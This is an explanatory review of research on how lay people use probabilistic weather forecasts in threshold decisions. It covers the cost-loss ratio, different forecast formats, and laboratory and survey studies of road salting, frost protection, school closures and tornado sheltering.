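# How lay people act on probabilistic forecasts, and how the format of the forecast changes their choices

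## What is a threshold decision, and when should a forecast trigger action?

A threshold decision is a choice between paying a known sum for protection and accepting the chance of a larger loss. Fruit growers face one on a cold night, as do airlines deciding how much fuel to load and road crews deciding whether to spread salt. The right choice depends on how likely the harmful event is, which most people learn from a forecast. Meteorologists worked out decades ago how the choice should depend on that probability. Psychologists, economists and data visualization researchers have since tested how people without training act on such forecasts, and whether their choices change when the forecast is a number, a sentence, a drawing or a spoken message. Most of their experiments are about the weather, and several use the same problem of a road that may freeze overnight.

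Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024), in *From Delays to Densities*, put the problem as follows. The participant runs a company that keeps the roads of a US town free of ice. Salting the roads for a night costs $1,000. If the participant does not salt and the temperature falls to 32°F or below, the company pays a penalty of $3,000. Each participant had a fictional budget of $12,000 for twelve nights, and on each night saw a forecast of the low temperature and chose. With two possible acts and two possible outcomes, a night can end in four ways:

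| | Road freezes | Road does not freeze |
|---|---|---|
| **Salt** | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **Do not salt** | $3,000 | $0 |

Write C for the cost of protecting, L for the loss, and p for the probability of the event. Salting costs C whatever the weather does. Not salting costs L with probability p and nothing with probability 1 − p, so over many such nights it costs p × L on average. Salting is therefore the cheaper act when

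p × L > C, that is, when p > C/L.

The quantity on the right is the cost-loss ratio. In this simple case it is also the action threshold, the probability above which protecting has the lower expected cost. For the road company it is 1,000/3,000, or about 33%. At exactly that probability, both options have the same expected cost, so the manager can choose either.

If the chance of freezing is 20%, leaving the road unsalted has an expected cost of 0.20 × $3,000 = $600. This is less than the $1,000 cost of salting, so the manager should not salt. At 40%, the expected cost rises to $1,200, so the manager should salt.

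The second answer saves money on average, although many people find it odd to salt a road that will probably not freeze. Over a hundred nights with a 40% chance of freezing, salting every night costs $100,000, and the salt is wasted on about sixty of them. Never salting costs about $120,000, because the road freezes about forty times. An observer who judged each decision to salt by whether the road froze would count more mistakes than successes, even though the manager was following the cheaper policy. This is why Roulston, Bolton and colleagues preferred to measure decision quality by expected profit in *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, which used an earlier version of the salting game with students at Penn State. Realized profit also depends on chance.

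The threshold depends on the user's stakes, not the weather. In the Penn State game, salt always cost 1,000 tokens, but the penalty ranged from 2,000 tokens on a Saturday night to 10,000 on a Wednesday, so the threshold was 50% on Saturdays and 10% on Wednesdays. A 30% chance of ice therefore justified salting on Wednesday but not on Saturday. Cost-loss ratios outside the laboratory tend to be low. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists published estimates of 0.125 for gritting winter roads, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.03 for drying raisins. A raisin grower with a ratio of 0.03 should act on a 5% chance of rain, even though the protection will be unnecessary on 19 out of 20 such days.

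Such differences are the main theoretical argument for publishing probabilities. A forecaster who issues only "ice" or "no ice" must pick a probability at which to switch between them, and that probability suits only users whose own ratio matches it. Wilks argues in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* that the forecaster is then, in effect, making the decision without knowing the decision maker's costs. Richardson measured the problem using European yes/no forecasts of rain five days ahead. Users with a ratio near 0.3 could obtain up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, while users below 0.2 or above 0.6 obtained none. Probability forecasts served a much wider range of users, provided that each acted at the right threshold. This condition matters a great deal because real people's choices depart from the rule.

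Wilks finds a structure similar to this model's, for forecasts without probabilities, in two 1922 papers by Ångström and Bilham. The meteorologist Jack Thompson apparently first proposed the version with probabilities in 1950. In 1952 he showed that any imperfect yes/no forecast leaves some users worse off than relying on the event's long-run frequency would. Glahn (2004), a former colleague of Thompson at the US Weather Bureau, counts the 1952 paper among the landmarks of the field. Allan Murphy developed the model further, and in 1977 found that probability forecasts keep their advantage unless their quality is quite poor.

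### From a probability to a temperature

Many experiments show participants a range of likely temperatures and leave them to judge the chance of freezing. To score the answers, researchers have to turn the threshold probability into a threshold temperature. Suppose the forecast is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the usual measure of its spread, or SD. The chance that the low is 32°F or below is

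p = Φ((32 − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Setting p equal to C/L and solving for the mean gives the forecast temperature at which the better act changes:

μ* = 32 − σ × Φ⁻¹(C/L).

For the road company, C/L is 1/3, and Φ⁻¹(1/3) is −0.43, because a third of a bell curve lies more than 0.43 SDs below its mean. With an SD of 1°F, the manager should salt when the forecast mean is below 32 + 0.43, or about 32.4°F. Stokes and colleagues give a range of 32.3 to 32.6°F because they built each forecast from 100 random draws, and the shapes differed a little.

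*Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) used higher stakes and wider forecasts. Participants played Red Cross workers deciding whether to send blankets to alpaca farmers in Peru. Blankets cost $1,000 a night, and a freeze without them cost $6,000, so participants should send blankets when the chance of a freeze exceeds 1/6. Since Φ⁻¹(1/6) is −0.97, a forecast with an SD of 2°F reaches that threshold when the most likely low is 32 + 2 × 0.97, or about 33.9°F, which is nearly 2°F above freezing.

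The same calculation gives the switching point for other combinations:

| Cost-loss ratio | SD 1°F | SD 2°F | SD 3°F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 32.4°F | 32.9°F | 33.3°F |
| 1/6 | 33.0°F | 33.9°F | 34.9°F |

When the ratio is below one half, a wider forecast raises the switching point, because more of the curve falls below 32°F for the same mean. Above one half, it lowers the switching point. Take two nights with a forecast mean of 33.5°F and a ratio of 1/6. If the SD is 1°F, the chance of freezing is about 7% and the blankets can stay in the warehouse. If the SD is 2°F, the chance is about 23% and the blankets should go out. A point forecast, which gives one value and no uncertainty, would be 33.5°F on both nights.

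Near the temperature at which people switch between protecting and not protecting, the same person may protect on one trial and not on the next. Researchers therefore fit a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve for the chance of protecting at each forecast temperature. The crossover temperature is where this curve passes 50%. If the fitted log-odds of protecting are a + b × temperature, the crossover is −a/b. The difference between the crossover and the optimal switching temperature shows whether the person tends to protect too readily or not readily enough.

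A decision is risky when someone fails to protect even though the probability is above the action threshold, and cautious when they protect even though it is below. Stokes and colleagues and Padilla and colleagues both call cautious decisions "conservative". A crossover temperature below the optimum indicates a lean toward risk, and one above it indicates caution. For example, someone in the alpaca task who stops sending blankets at 33°F, with an SD of 2°F, leaves the animals uncovered at a 31% chance of freezing, nearly twice the threshold.

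A group's average crossover can be close to the optimum even if nobody in it decided well, because half the members may switch a degree too low and the other half a degree too high. Counts of risky and cautious decisions help to expose such cases, and Stokes and colleagues report both. Neither figure measures how much money a mistake loses, and a mistake loses little when the probability is close to the threshold.

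### Conditions on the rule

The simple rule applies when protection prevents the whole loss, but protection often prevents only part of it. Richardson shows that the threshold is then the cost of acting divided by the part of the loss that acting prevents. If a salted road that freezes still causes $1,000 of damage, salting saves $2,000 instead of $3,000, and the threshold rises from 33% to 50%. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) applies this version to ice on power lines. Sending a ground crew costs $50,000 and the avoidable loss is $400,000, so the threshold is one in eight.

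The rule also assumes that losing $3,000 is exactly three times as bad as losing $1,000. Economists call a person with such preferences risk-neutral. Many people are not risk-neutral and would rather have $1,000 for certain than a coin flip for $2,000. Richardson's method for finding the threshold takes this into account. It gives the best outcome (no expense) a value of 1 and the worst (the $3,000 penalty) a value of 0, and the manager then says where paying $1,000 for certain falls on that scale. The threshold is one minus the answer. A risk-neutral manager answers 0.67 and acts when the forecast probability reaches 33%. A manager who dreads the penalty may answer 0.75, and should act at 25%.

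Risk aversion therefore lowers the threshold, so users protect more often. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, described the same tendency in an operator with little capital, who wants above all to avoid a run of losses and so protects more often than is optimal in the long run. Risk-averse users may be the norm. Matte, Boucher and colleagues (2017), in *Moving beyond the cost–loss ratio*, object to the standard model because, they argue, decision makers in real emergencies are rarely risk-neutral.

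Risk aversion can justify salting below the threshold. At a 20% chance of freezing, not salting has an expected cost of $600, but the cost varies from night to night with a standard deviation of $1,200. Salting always costs $1,000. A manager who salts anyway pays an extra $400 on average to avoid the variation, much as a householder pays for insurance, and it would be harsh to call that an error. Risk aversion can't justify the risky decision not to salt above the threshold, because salting there is cheaper on average and also free of variation. Scoring both kinds of departure as equally irrational is therefore fair only if participants are close to risk-neutral. That is plausible when the stakes are tiny. Stokes and colleagues paid a bonus of five cents for every $1,000 left in the budget, so an unsalted freeze cost a participant fifteen cents.

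The probabilities must also be reliable, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Owens and Riley (2017), in *Probabilistic Solar Wind Forecasting Using Large Ensembles of Near‐Sun Conditions*, applied Murphy's analysis to satellite and power-grid operators deciding whether to switch their systems to a safe mode. They stress that a probability adds value only when it measures the uncertainty accurately. *A plug-in energy-balance freezing module for transformer frost nowcasting without leaf-sensor inputs* (2026) corrects its probabilities against separate data before applying the rule. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) gives C/L as the optimal threshold for perfectly calibrated forecasts, but searches a range of thresholds instead of adopting C/L as its operating trigger. In the laboratory, researchers can ensure that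 the probabilities are correct, as Roulston and colleagues did by drawing each night's temperature from the same distribution used for the forecast.

Finally, the model covers only yes-or-no choices and treats each one as independent. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, list the restriction to binary decisions as a critical limit of the usual measure of forecast value. Some real choices are also linked. Frost can destroy an orchard's crop only once, so Monday's decision changes what is at stake on Tuesday. False alarms may also do more harm than wasting salt. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds a penalty for the trust that users lose after repeated false alarms, and another for losses that build on one another. The salting and alpaca games leave all this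 out, which makes them easy to score but somewhat unlike a road manager's real work.

### Forms of forecast

The economists Nelson and Winter (1960), in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*, suggested that better communication could make forecasts more valuable even without any improvement in forecasting skill. The formats below can all describe the same night. Suppose the forecast distribution has a mean of 34°F and an SD of 2°F, which puts the chance of 32°F or below at about 16%.

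A percentage gives that chance directly, as in "a 16% chance of freezing." A frequency gives it as a count, such as "16 nights out of 100 like this one." Some psychologists, such as Gerd Gigerenzer, think counts are easier to reason with because they resemble the way people encounter chance in daily life. With either format, a reader who has worked out the threshold only needs to compare the figure with it.

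A hedge is a word, such as "might" or "possibly," that signals uncertainty without quantifying it. Readers of "The road might freeze tonight" have to guess the probability, and their guesses differ widely. Hedges can also accompany numbers. Stokes and colleagues wrote two versions of their text forecast with identical figures, using "is" to introduce the most likely low in one and "might be around" in the other.

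An interval is a range said to contain the outcome with a stated probability. For this night the 50% interval runs from about 32.7 to 35.3°F and the 95% interval from about 30.1 to 37.9°F. The reader has to infer the chance of freezing from these ranges. Half the probability lies outside the 50% interval, and if it divides evenly, a quarter lies below 32.7°F, so the chance of 32°F or less must be under 25%. That is low enough to decide against salting if the threshold is 33%, but if the threshold is one in six (about 17%), the reader can't tell whether to salt. The text forecasts of Stokes and colleagues likewise gave the most likely low, a 50% interval, the full range and a remark on whether warmer or cooler values were more likely, but not the chance of freezing.

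Some of the Penn State students received a similar format, a point forecast plus or minus its standard error, and were told that the true low had a two-thirds chance of falling inside the range. That leaves about a one-in-six chance that the low falls below the range. Salting whenever the bottom of the range is below 32°F is therefore close to the correct rule when the penalty is six times the cost of salting, as it was on Thursdays, but it is the wrong rule on other nights. Roulston and colleagues varied the penalty partly to distinguish people who used this shortcut from people who weighed the stakes.

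A density plot is a smooth curve drawn above a temperature axis, higher over more likely temperatures. The area under the curve over any range shows the probability of that range, so the chance of freezing is the share of the total area to the left of 32°F. On this night, that area is a thin tail holding about a sixth of the total, a share the reader has to judge by eye.

A quantile dotplot replaces the area with a fixed number of dots stacked above the same axis, each representing an equal share of the probability. With twenty dots, each is worth 5%. The reader counts the dots at or to the left of 32°F and multiplies by five; here there are three, for 15%. The reader can also apply the decision rule by counting dots. At a ratio of 1/3, the manager should salt when seven or more of the twenty dots are at or below freezing, and at a ratio of 1/6, the aid worker should send blankets at four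 or more. Dots are coarser than an area, and Padilla and colleagues went from twenty to fifty in their second experiment because twenty distorted the shape of the narrowest forecasts. The format also needs explaining. In a pilot study by Stokes and colleagues, participants ranked the dotplot as vaguer than the density plot, but in a second pilot, which included an explanation, they ranked it as more concrete.

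Even when a spoken forecast uses the same words as a written one, listeners tend to hear slow speech, long pauses and rising pitch as signs that the speaker is unsure. Stokes and colleagues generated their recordings with Google's speech synthesis tools. To make one version sound less certain, they used the hedged text, inserted a pause of 0.2 seconds before each number, slowed the numbers to 65% of normal speed and the hedges to 70%, and lowered the pitch of both by 5%. Listeners working out how much of the probability lies below 32°F also have to remember the interval or replay the recording, while readers can look back at the text.

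## Do people decide better with a probability than with a single number?

Publishing probabilities helps only if people can act on them, and for decades psychologists gave forecasters reasons to doubt that they can. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in the 1970s that people judge chances by mental shortcuts, which usually work but produce errors in predictable directions. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, sets out what this could mean for weather forecasts. People sometimes treat a probability near zero as zero. When every option is a loss, as it is for the road manager, they also tend to prefer a gamble to a certain cost. Either habit could lead someone to leave a road unsalted when the chance of ice is small but large enough to justify salting.

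Many forecasters went further and concluded that the public is better off without probabilities. *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), a review for the UK Met Office, reports that discussions often begin by assuming that people do not understand probabilities. Some professional users have also asked for less information. LeClerc quotes a US Army general who told atmospheric scientists in 2013 that his engineers needed "less data and more decision-level information."

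The psychological research did not quite justify that conclusion, because it mostly compared people with an ideal reasoner. A forecaster deciding what to publish needs to know whether people choose better with a probability than without one. Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn (2009) asked this question, and researchers at Penn State had already tested it.

### The Penn State experiment

Roulston and colleagues recruited 51 students, few of them meteorologists, to play three games of 30 nights each. Students started each game with 30,000 tokens, exactly enough to salt the road every night at 1,000 tokens a night. The penalty for not salting before a freeze changed with the day of the week, and on five nights out of seven it was high enough to put the action threshold at 17% or lower. At the end, the experimenters picked one game at random and paid each student a dollar for every 1,000 tokens they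 had left from that game.

All the students saw the same forecast temperatures in the same order. Seventeen received only a point forecast and a general statement that the error averaged about 2°F. Another 19 also saw the standard error for each night, and the remaining 15 saw both the standard error and the probability of freezing. The first group therefore knew that forecasts could be wrong but had no way to tell which nights were more uncertain.

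| Forecast | Expected profit, game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Average of games | Variance of profit (millions) | Realized profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 14,330 | 19,750 | 8,460 | 14,180 | 46.4 | 14,530 |
| With standard error | 16,550 | 20,600 | 9,610 | 15,590 | 32.0 | 14,530 |
| With standard error and freeze probability | 17,260 | 20,610 | 9,630 | 15,840 | 33.8 | 14,690 |

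Showing people the standard error raised expected profit by about 1,400 tokens a game. The point-forecast group's choices cost an expected 15,820 tokens, and the standard-error group's cost 14,410, or 9% less. Showing the freeze probability added another 250 tokens of profit, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Students with the extra information also took less risk. A salted night has a fixed cost, while an unsalted one adds a variance of L²p(1 − p), where L is the penalty and p is the chance of freezing. The variances in the table correspond to a standard deviation of about 6,800 tokens a game for the point-forecast group and 5,700 for the standard-error group. Students could earn more while taking less risk because most of the thresholds were low, so better decisions often meant salting more.

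The students' actual balances showed almost none of this. Realized profits were nearly identical across the groups, and in the second game the point-forecast group finished ahead. A single freeze could cost 10,000 tokens, so chance could hide the difference over only ninety nights. A student comparing balances with a friend in another group might reasonably have decided that the standard error was useless.

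The benefit also shrank from game to game. Having the standard error accounted for 45% of the variation in expected profit among students in the first game, 10% in the second and 6% in the third, where the effect was no longer significant at the 5% level. Roulston and colleagues attribute much of the decline to differences in the forecasts between games. They compared the optimal rule with a crude one, salting whenever the point forecast was within 2°F of freezing. The two rules differed on six nights of the first game, but on only two nights of the second and three of the third, so the standard error had fewer chances to improve a decision in the later games. The students may also have learned from experience, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations because they did not vary the order of the games.

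Freeze probabilities may still be useful. Everyone in the experiment who received a freeze probability also received a standard error, and with only 15 students in the last group, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. The standard error may also have been unusually helpful in this game, because on the five nights with low thresholds, salting whenever the bottom of the range fell below freezing was close to the right rule.

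Roulston and Kaplan (2009), in *A laboratory-based study of understanding of uncertainty*, found that students who saw intervals as well as the expected temperature were more likely to pick the most probable of several outcomes, whatever subject they studied. In the same year, Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn found that uncertainty information also improved decisions in a road-salting task. When they gave people a point forecast and the option of seeing more, 85% chose to see the uncertainty. According to LeClerc, however, participants in that study did not benefit from a stated probability when it was low but still high enough to justify salting.

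### Percentages, frequencies and advice

*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports three experiments that extended the road-salting game, which LeClerc's dissertation describes in detail. Salting cost $1,000 a night and failing to salt before a freeze cost $6,000, so salting had the lower expected cost whenever the chance of freezing was 17% or higher. Students at the University of Washington made 120 decisions and learned the actual temperature after each one. They earned a real dollar for every $1,000 of their final balance above $24,000, the amount someone who salted every night would have had left.

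The first experiment compared four forecasts. One gave only the expected low, such as 35°F. The other three each added a percentage ("a 20% chance"), a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this") or a recommendation on whether to salt. The recommendation came from a fictional computer system, the Decision Support Aid, which followed the cost-loss rule exactly.

The researchers also varied the accuracy of the forecasts. For 60 nights the error averaged 3.3°F. For the other 60 they kept the same forecast temperatures but doubled the standard deviation, which raised the average error to 6.5°F. About half of the 284 students in the analysis had the small errors first, and the rest had the large ones first. Many students had used up their budgets by the last month, so LeClerc compared only the first month at each level of accuracy. The table shows how much more students' choices cost per night,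 on average, than the best possible choices.

| Forecast | Small errors, seen first | Large errors, seen second | Large errors, seen first | Small errors, seen second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single temperature | $140 | $521 | $453 | $179 |
| With percentage | $91 | $355 | $452 | $165 |
| With frequency | $89 | $320 | $400 | $165 |
| With advice | $127 | $459 | $382 | $169 |

Among students who began with small errors, those shown a percentage or a frequency made significantly better choices than those shown a single temperature. The percentage and frequency groups did about equally well. Advice alone did not significantly improve choices. The frequency group clearly did better than the advice group, but the percentage group's lead over the advice group could have been due to chance.

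Students who received advice did poorly only because they disregarded it. Following it every night would have earned the best possible score. LeClerc suggests that they did not trust a recommendation based on someone else's tolerance for risk. The low threshold for recommending salt also made the system look unreliable, as false alarms do with real warnings. On the large-error nights, the chance of freezing was never below 26%, so the system recommended salt every time, even though the road could be expected to stay above freezing on nearly two nights in three.

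Advice also doesn't show how much ignoring it would cost. The recommendation is to salt the road whether the chance of ice is 18% or 50%, but leaving it unsalted adds only $80 to the expected cost at 18%, compared with $2,000 at 50%. Students who see the percentage and salt too rarely can at least choose to skip the nights when ice is less likely.

In the second experiment, Joslyn and LeClerc tried explaining the advice. Some students read the arithmetic behind the 17% threshold, and others read why following the advice would pay off in the long run even if it often seemed wrong on a given night. Neither explanation significantly improved decisions or trust. The average expected cost was $1,075 a night with the arithmetic, $1,074 with the long-run explanation, $1,082 with advice alone and $1,094 with no advice.

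Even so, on nights with a 10% to 23% chance of freezing, students given unexplained advice chose wrongly 35% of the time, compared with 41% for students given no advice. Mistakes so close to the threshold cost little, which is probably why the improvement hardly affected the average cost.

In the third experiment, expected costs were $1,034 a night with advice and a percentage, $1,054 with advice and a frequency, and $1,121 with a single temperature. LeClerc concludes that combining advice with a probability works best, but this experiment had no group that received a probability without advice. Comparing it with the first experiment does not settle the matter. Students there who saw percentages alone and began with small errors had a lower expected cost on the small-error nights, about $1,015, but the combined group beat its own control group by more. An earlier conference summary, *The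 Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011), reported that adding advice to uncertainty estimates brought no further improvement. The evidence for adding a probability to advice is therefore much stronger than the evidence for adding advice to a probability.

### When forecasts become less accurate

Larger forecast errors led to worse decisions with every format. For students who began with small errors, the change to larger ones increased the nightly shortfall by $382 with a single temperature, $264 with a percentage and $231 with a frequency. The claim that probabilities reduce the effect of forecast error is based on these differences.

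The likely reason is that larger forecast errors make freezing more probable even when the expected temperature stays the same. LeClerc compared 22 nights on which salting was right in both the small-error and large-error versions. The average chance of freezing was 27% in the small-error version and 38% in the large-error version. Students who could see a probability salted more often when the chance was higher, on 72% of the nights instead of 64%. Those without one salted less often, on 58% instead of 63%. They saw the same forecast temperatures in both versions, and presumably noticed only that the large-error forecasts were less reliable.

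The order of the two blocks mattered more than the title of the 2012 paper suggests. Among students who began with large forecast errors, the quality of decisions did not differ significantly between the four formats, even after the forecasts improved. The advantage of probabilities in the first experiment therefore comes from the 150 students who saw the better forecasts first. LeClerc thinks the early errors had a lasting effect on how students used the later forecasts. If so, a forecaster who introduces probabilities after a run of bad forecasts may see little benefit for some time.

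Students also rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 5. Among those who began with small errors, the average was 2.82 with a frequency, 2.58 with a percentage, 2.21 with advice and 2.14 with a single temperature. They trusted the frequency and the percentage significantly more than the single temperature, though every average was below the middle of the scale. In the third experiment, participants again trusted advice with a frequency more than a single temperature (2.77 against 2.43), but they trusted advice with a percentage about as much as the single temperature (2.47).

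Uncertainty estimates raised trust in the forecasts, but trust still fell when errors grew, and the fall did not differ significantly between formats. LeClerc's description of the estimates as a kind of insulation against distrust is therefore stronger than the ratings support. Trust also partly recovered when the forecasts improved, although LeClerc writes that trust, once lost, could not be regained. Students who began with large errors gave those forecasts an average rating of 2.02 and the more accurate ones that followed 2.36, still well below the 2.86 that other students gave the same accurate forecasts when they saw them first.

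### Harder tasks and a different setting

Choosing whether to salt is a simple decision, and a probability might be harder to use when people have more to think about. *The use of uncertainty forecasts in complex decision tasks* (Joslyn and Grounds, 2015) tested this by giving some participants this choice and others three possible responses, with rules for when to use each. Participants saw a single temperature, either alone or with a freeze probability, advice, or both. Those who saw a probability did better overall, and the harder task did not reduce their advantage.

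The researchers also showed some participants forecasts near freezing and others forecasts well below it, where the need for salt should have been obvious. Probabilities still helped, but people unexpectedly made worse decisions with the colder forecasts, and specific advice became useful. Advice may therefore help when the right action is clear but people still fail to take it.

Han and Joslyn (2022) found a similar result with snow in *The Advantages of Numeric Uncertainty Information in Complex Decision-Making Task*. They asked 178 people to advise schools on 61 occasions. Participants lost two points for advising a school to close. In the simpler version, they lost eight if the school stayed open and six inches of snow or more fell, so closing was the better choice when the probability of that much snow was above 25%. A second version added the option of a delayed opening for one point,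 so participants had to weigh the probability of at least an inch of snow as well as the probability of at least six inches.

People who saw probabilities fell an average of 7.4 points short of the best expected score, compared with 11.9 for people who saw only the expected snowfall. Probabilities helped in both versions, but people's mistakes leaned toward risk when they had two options and toward caution when they had three. The third option, a delay, may have offered an inexpensive way to do something without closing the school.

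The benefit has not appeared in every test. *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016) moved the road game online, shortened it to 60 nights and paid everyone one dollar regardless of how well they played. Among the 249 people in the analysis, neither a probability nor advice significantly improved the expected value of decisions. People given probabilities did match their salting more closely to the risk. They salted on 67% of the nights above the threshold and 16% of those below it, compared with 61% and 25% for everyone else. They also trusted the forecasts more than people given a single temperature did (average ratings of 3.22 and 2.74). The flat payment may have weakened the effect on decisions by giving people less reason to work out what each choice would cost.

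### How much of the worry remains

The wider research mostly favors giving probabilities. Ripberger and colleagues (2022) systematically reviewed the literature in *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* and concluded that ordinary people can use probabilities, and generally make better decisions with them, if forecasters present them well. Mylne reaches the same conclusion but draws heavily on that review, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

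None of the road-salting or school-closure experiments found that adding a probability made decisions significantly worse overall, so they give little support to the fear that probabilities confuse people who could use a single number. People may still misunderstand what the probability refers to. Murphy and colleagues argued in 1980 that people know what "30% chance" means but have trouble identifying the event it describes. Some people, for example, think a 30% chance of rain means rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the day. The road-salting game avoids this problem by defining the event exactly, as a low of 32°F or less tonight, which public forecasts do not always do.

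The results also don't show that people reason as the cost-loss rule requires. In Joslyn and LeClerc's game, always salting would have cost $1,000 a night. The students who had percentages and saw the small-error nights first made choices with an expected cost of about $1,015 on those nights and about $1,355 on the large-error nights that followed. The probability helped them, but on average they would have done better to ignore the forecast and salt every night. This was not true of the Penn State students. Salting every night would have left them with nothing, while all three groups had expected profits of more than 14,000 tokens a game.

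The older concern about low probabilities also has some support. On nights close to the threshold in Joslyn and LeClerc's first experiment, students given percentages salted unnecessarily 10% of the time, compared with 30% for students given a single temperature. But when the chance of ice was between 17% and 23%, and the rule favored salting, the students given percentages left the road unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for the single-temperature group.

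## At what probability do lay people act?

The students who left the road unsalted at a 20% chance of ice could have made either of two mistakes. They may have read 20% as a smaller chance, one below the 17% threshold. Or they may have understood the figure but wanted a higher chance, say 40%, before spending $1,000. A clearer forecast helps people who make the first mistake but does little for people who make the second.

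### Thresholds in a national survey

The broadest evidence on people's thresholds is an online survey of the US public from November 2006. In *Understanding the Use of Forecast Uncertainty Information in Decision Making*, Morss, Lazo and Demuth analyzed the answers of 1,465 people who used weather forecasts. About half imagined managing a reservoir that would flood a town if four inches of rain fell, and the rest imagined growing fruit that would freeze below 32°F. Either event would cost them $100,000. Protection cost $10,000 for some respondents and $20,000 for others, so protecting minimized expected cost when the chance of damage was above 10% or 20%, respectively. Each person saw nine forecasts in random order, four of which gave the chance of damage as a percentage. Respondents had no real money at stake and did not learn how their decisions turned out.

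The researchers set aside 232 people who gave the same answer to all nine forecasts. The others divided as follows:

| Lowest stated chance at which they protected | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 40% | 36% |
| None of the four | 23% |
| No consistent order | 15% |

Only 26% of participants were consistently choosing protection by the time the chance reached 20%. At a 40% chance, 37% of the reservoir managers and 25% of the fruit growers still did nothing, accepting an expected loss of $40,000 to save at most $20,000. The true shares who did nothing were probably higher, because the analysis excluded 232 people, 183 of whom had refused protection every time. Counting them would raise the unprotected share at a 40% chance from about three in ten to nearly four in ten.

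People who faced a $10,000 cost of protection should have acted at lower probabilities than people who faced a $20,000 cost, but the two groups protected about equally often. Each respondent saw only one cost, and may have given it little thought without another to compare it to. Allan, Ripberger and colleagues (2020), in *Probability versus Consequences in Public Perceptions of Tornado Risk*, discuss "probability neglect," a tendency to disregard how likely an event is. The survey respondents did nearly the opposite, since they responded to the probability but neglected the cost. The published version of the study, *Examining the use of weather forecasts in decision scenarios* (2010), concludes that most of them did not follow the simplest cost-loss model.

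Many people acted even when the forecast gave no probability. Among the fruit growers, 72% protected the crop when the forecast low was 33°F, almost as many as the 75% who protected it at a 40% chance of frost. When the forecast low was 37°F, 22% still protected it. They evidently assumed that a point forecast could be wrong by several degrees. Adding a range to the 33°F forecast, such as 31 to 35°F, did not change the choices of 70% of the growers.

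Morss and colleagues also asked people directly at what probability they would act. The answers varied widely, and the average was higher for moving a picnic indoors because of rain than for covering garden plants against frost. The questions gave no monetary values for the outcomes, so no answer was wrong. Respondents in the reservoir and fruit scenarios did not rate how likely the damage felt to them, so it is unclear why so many would act only at 40% or more.

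### Separating the judgment from the threshold

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people decide whether a faint sound or light was there. A listener may miss a tone because it is hard to hear, or because the listener wants to be sure before reporting one. Sensitivity is how well the listener can tell a tone from silence. The criterion is how strong an impression the listener needs before answering yes. A listener who lowers the criterion catches more tones but also reports more that were never played.

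In *Sources of Bias in Naturalistic Decision Making Under Risk*, a University of Washington dissertation, Qin (2024) applied the same analysis to weather decisions. Here the impression is how likely the event seems to a person, and the criterion is the perceived probability above which that person takes protective action. Participants rated the likelihood on every trial and then chose whether to act. If someone acted on 20 of 50 trials, Qin's method would rank the 50 ratings from highest to lowest and place the criterion between the 20th and the 21st. If those two ratings were 42% and 38%, the criterion would be about 40%. Ratings that were too low would suggest that the person underestimated the probability, while accurate ratings with a high criterion would suggest that the person required too high a probability before acting.

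Qin first reanalyzed two tornado experiments from *The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses*. Participants lost 1,000 points if a tornado struck when they had not sheltered. They gave up 90 points to shelter in one experiment and 270 in the other, so they should have sheltered when the chance of a tornado was above 9% or 27%, respectively. Their estimated criteria, the chances above which they did shelter, averaged 31% and 41%. Participants also overestimated the danger. In the first experiment they put the chance of a tornado at 34% on average, when tornadoes struck on 24% of trials, and in the second they put it at 43%, when the true figure was 38%. These overestimates should have made them shelter too often, but their criteria were so high that they sheltered too rarely.

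In three new experiments, participants advised farmers whether to plant a regular crop or a drought-resistant one, after seeing a forecast such as "a 35% chance of drought." In the loss version, the regular crop lost 400 points in a drought and nothing otherwise, while the resistant crop always lost 100. In the gain version, the regular crop earned 400 points without a drought and nothing with one, while the resistant crop always earned 300. The two versions differ only in their starting balance, and in both the resistant crop has the better expected result when the chance of drought is above 25%. Lowering the resistant crop's payoff moved this threshold to 50% or 75%. Participants earned a bonus that depended on their points.

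| Experiment | Framing | Optimal threshold | Estimated criterion | Threshold people reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (96 people) | Gain | 25% | 31.0% | 40.6% |
| 1 | Loss | 25% | 33.8% | 46.2% |
| 2 (157 people) | Loss | 25% | 35.0% | 44.4% |
| 2 | Loss | 50% | 48.4% | 51.8% |
| 2 | Loss | 75% | 58.1% | 58.9% |
| 3 (558 people) | Gain | 25% | 32.5% | 39.0% |
| 3 | Loss | 25% | 36.6% | 44.3% |
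| 3 | Gain | 50% | 43.0% | 48.0% |
| 3 | Loss | 50% | 44.4% | 49.5% |

People's thresholds for acting clustered toward the middle of the scale. They demanded too high a chance when the optimum was 25% and too low a chance when it was 75%. Unlike the survey respondents, they responded to the stakes, but across the tornado and drought experiments their thresholds moved only about 40% to 60% as far as the optimum did. Their likelihood ratings were slightly too high on average and barely changed with the stakes or the framing. The evidence therefore favors the second explanation, that people understood the probability reasonably well but placed the threshold badly.

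Framing had a much smaller effect. In the first experiment, the difference between the gain and loss criteria could have been due to chance. In the third, which had almost six times as many people, the difference was statistically significant but averaged only 2.7 percentage points.

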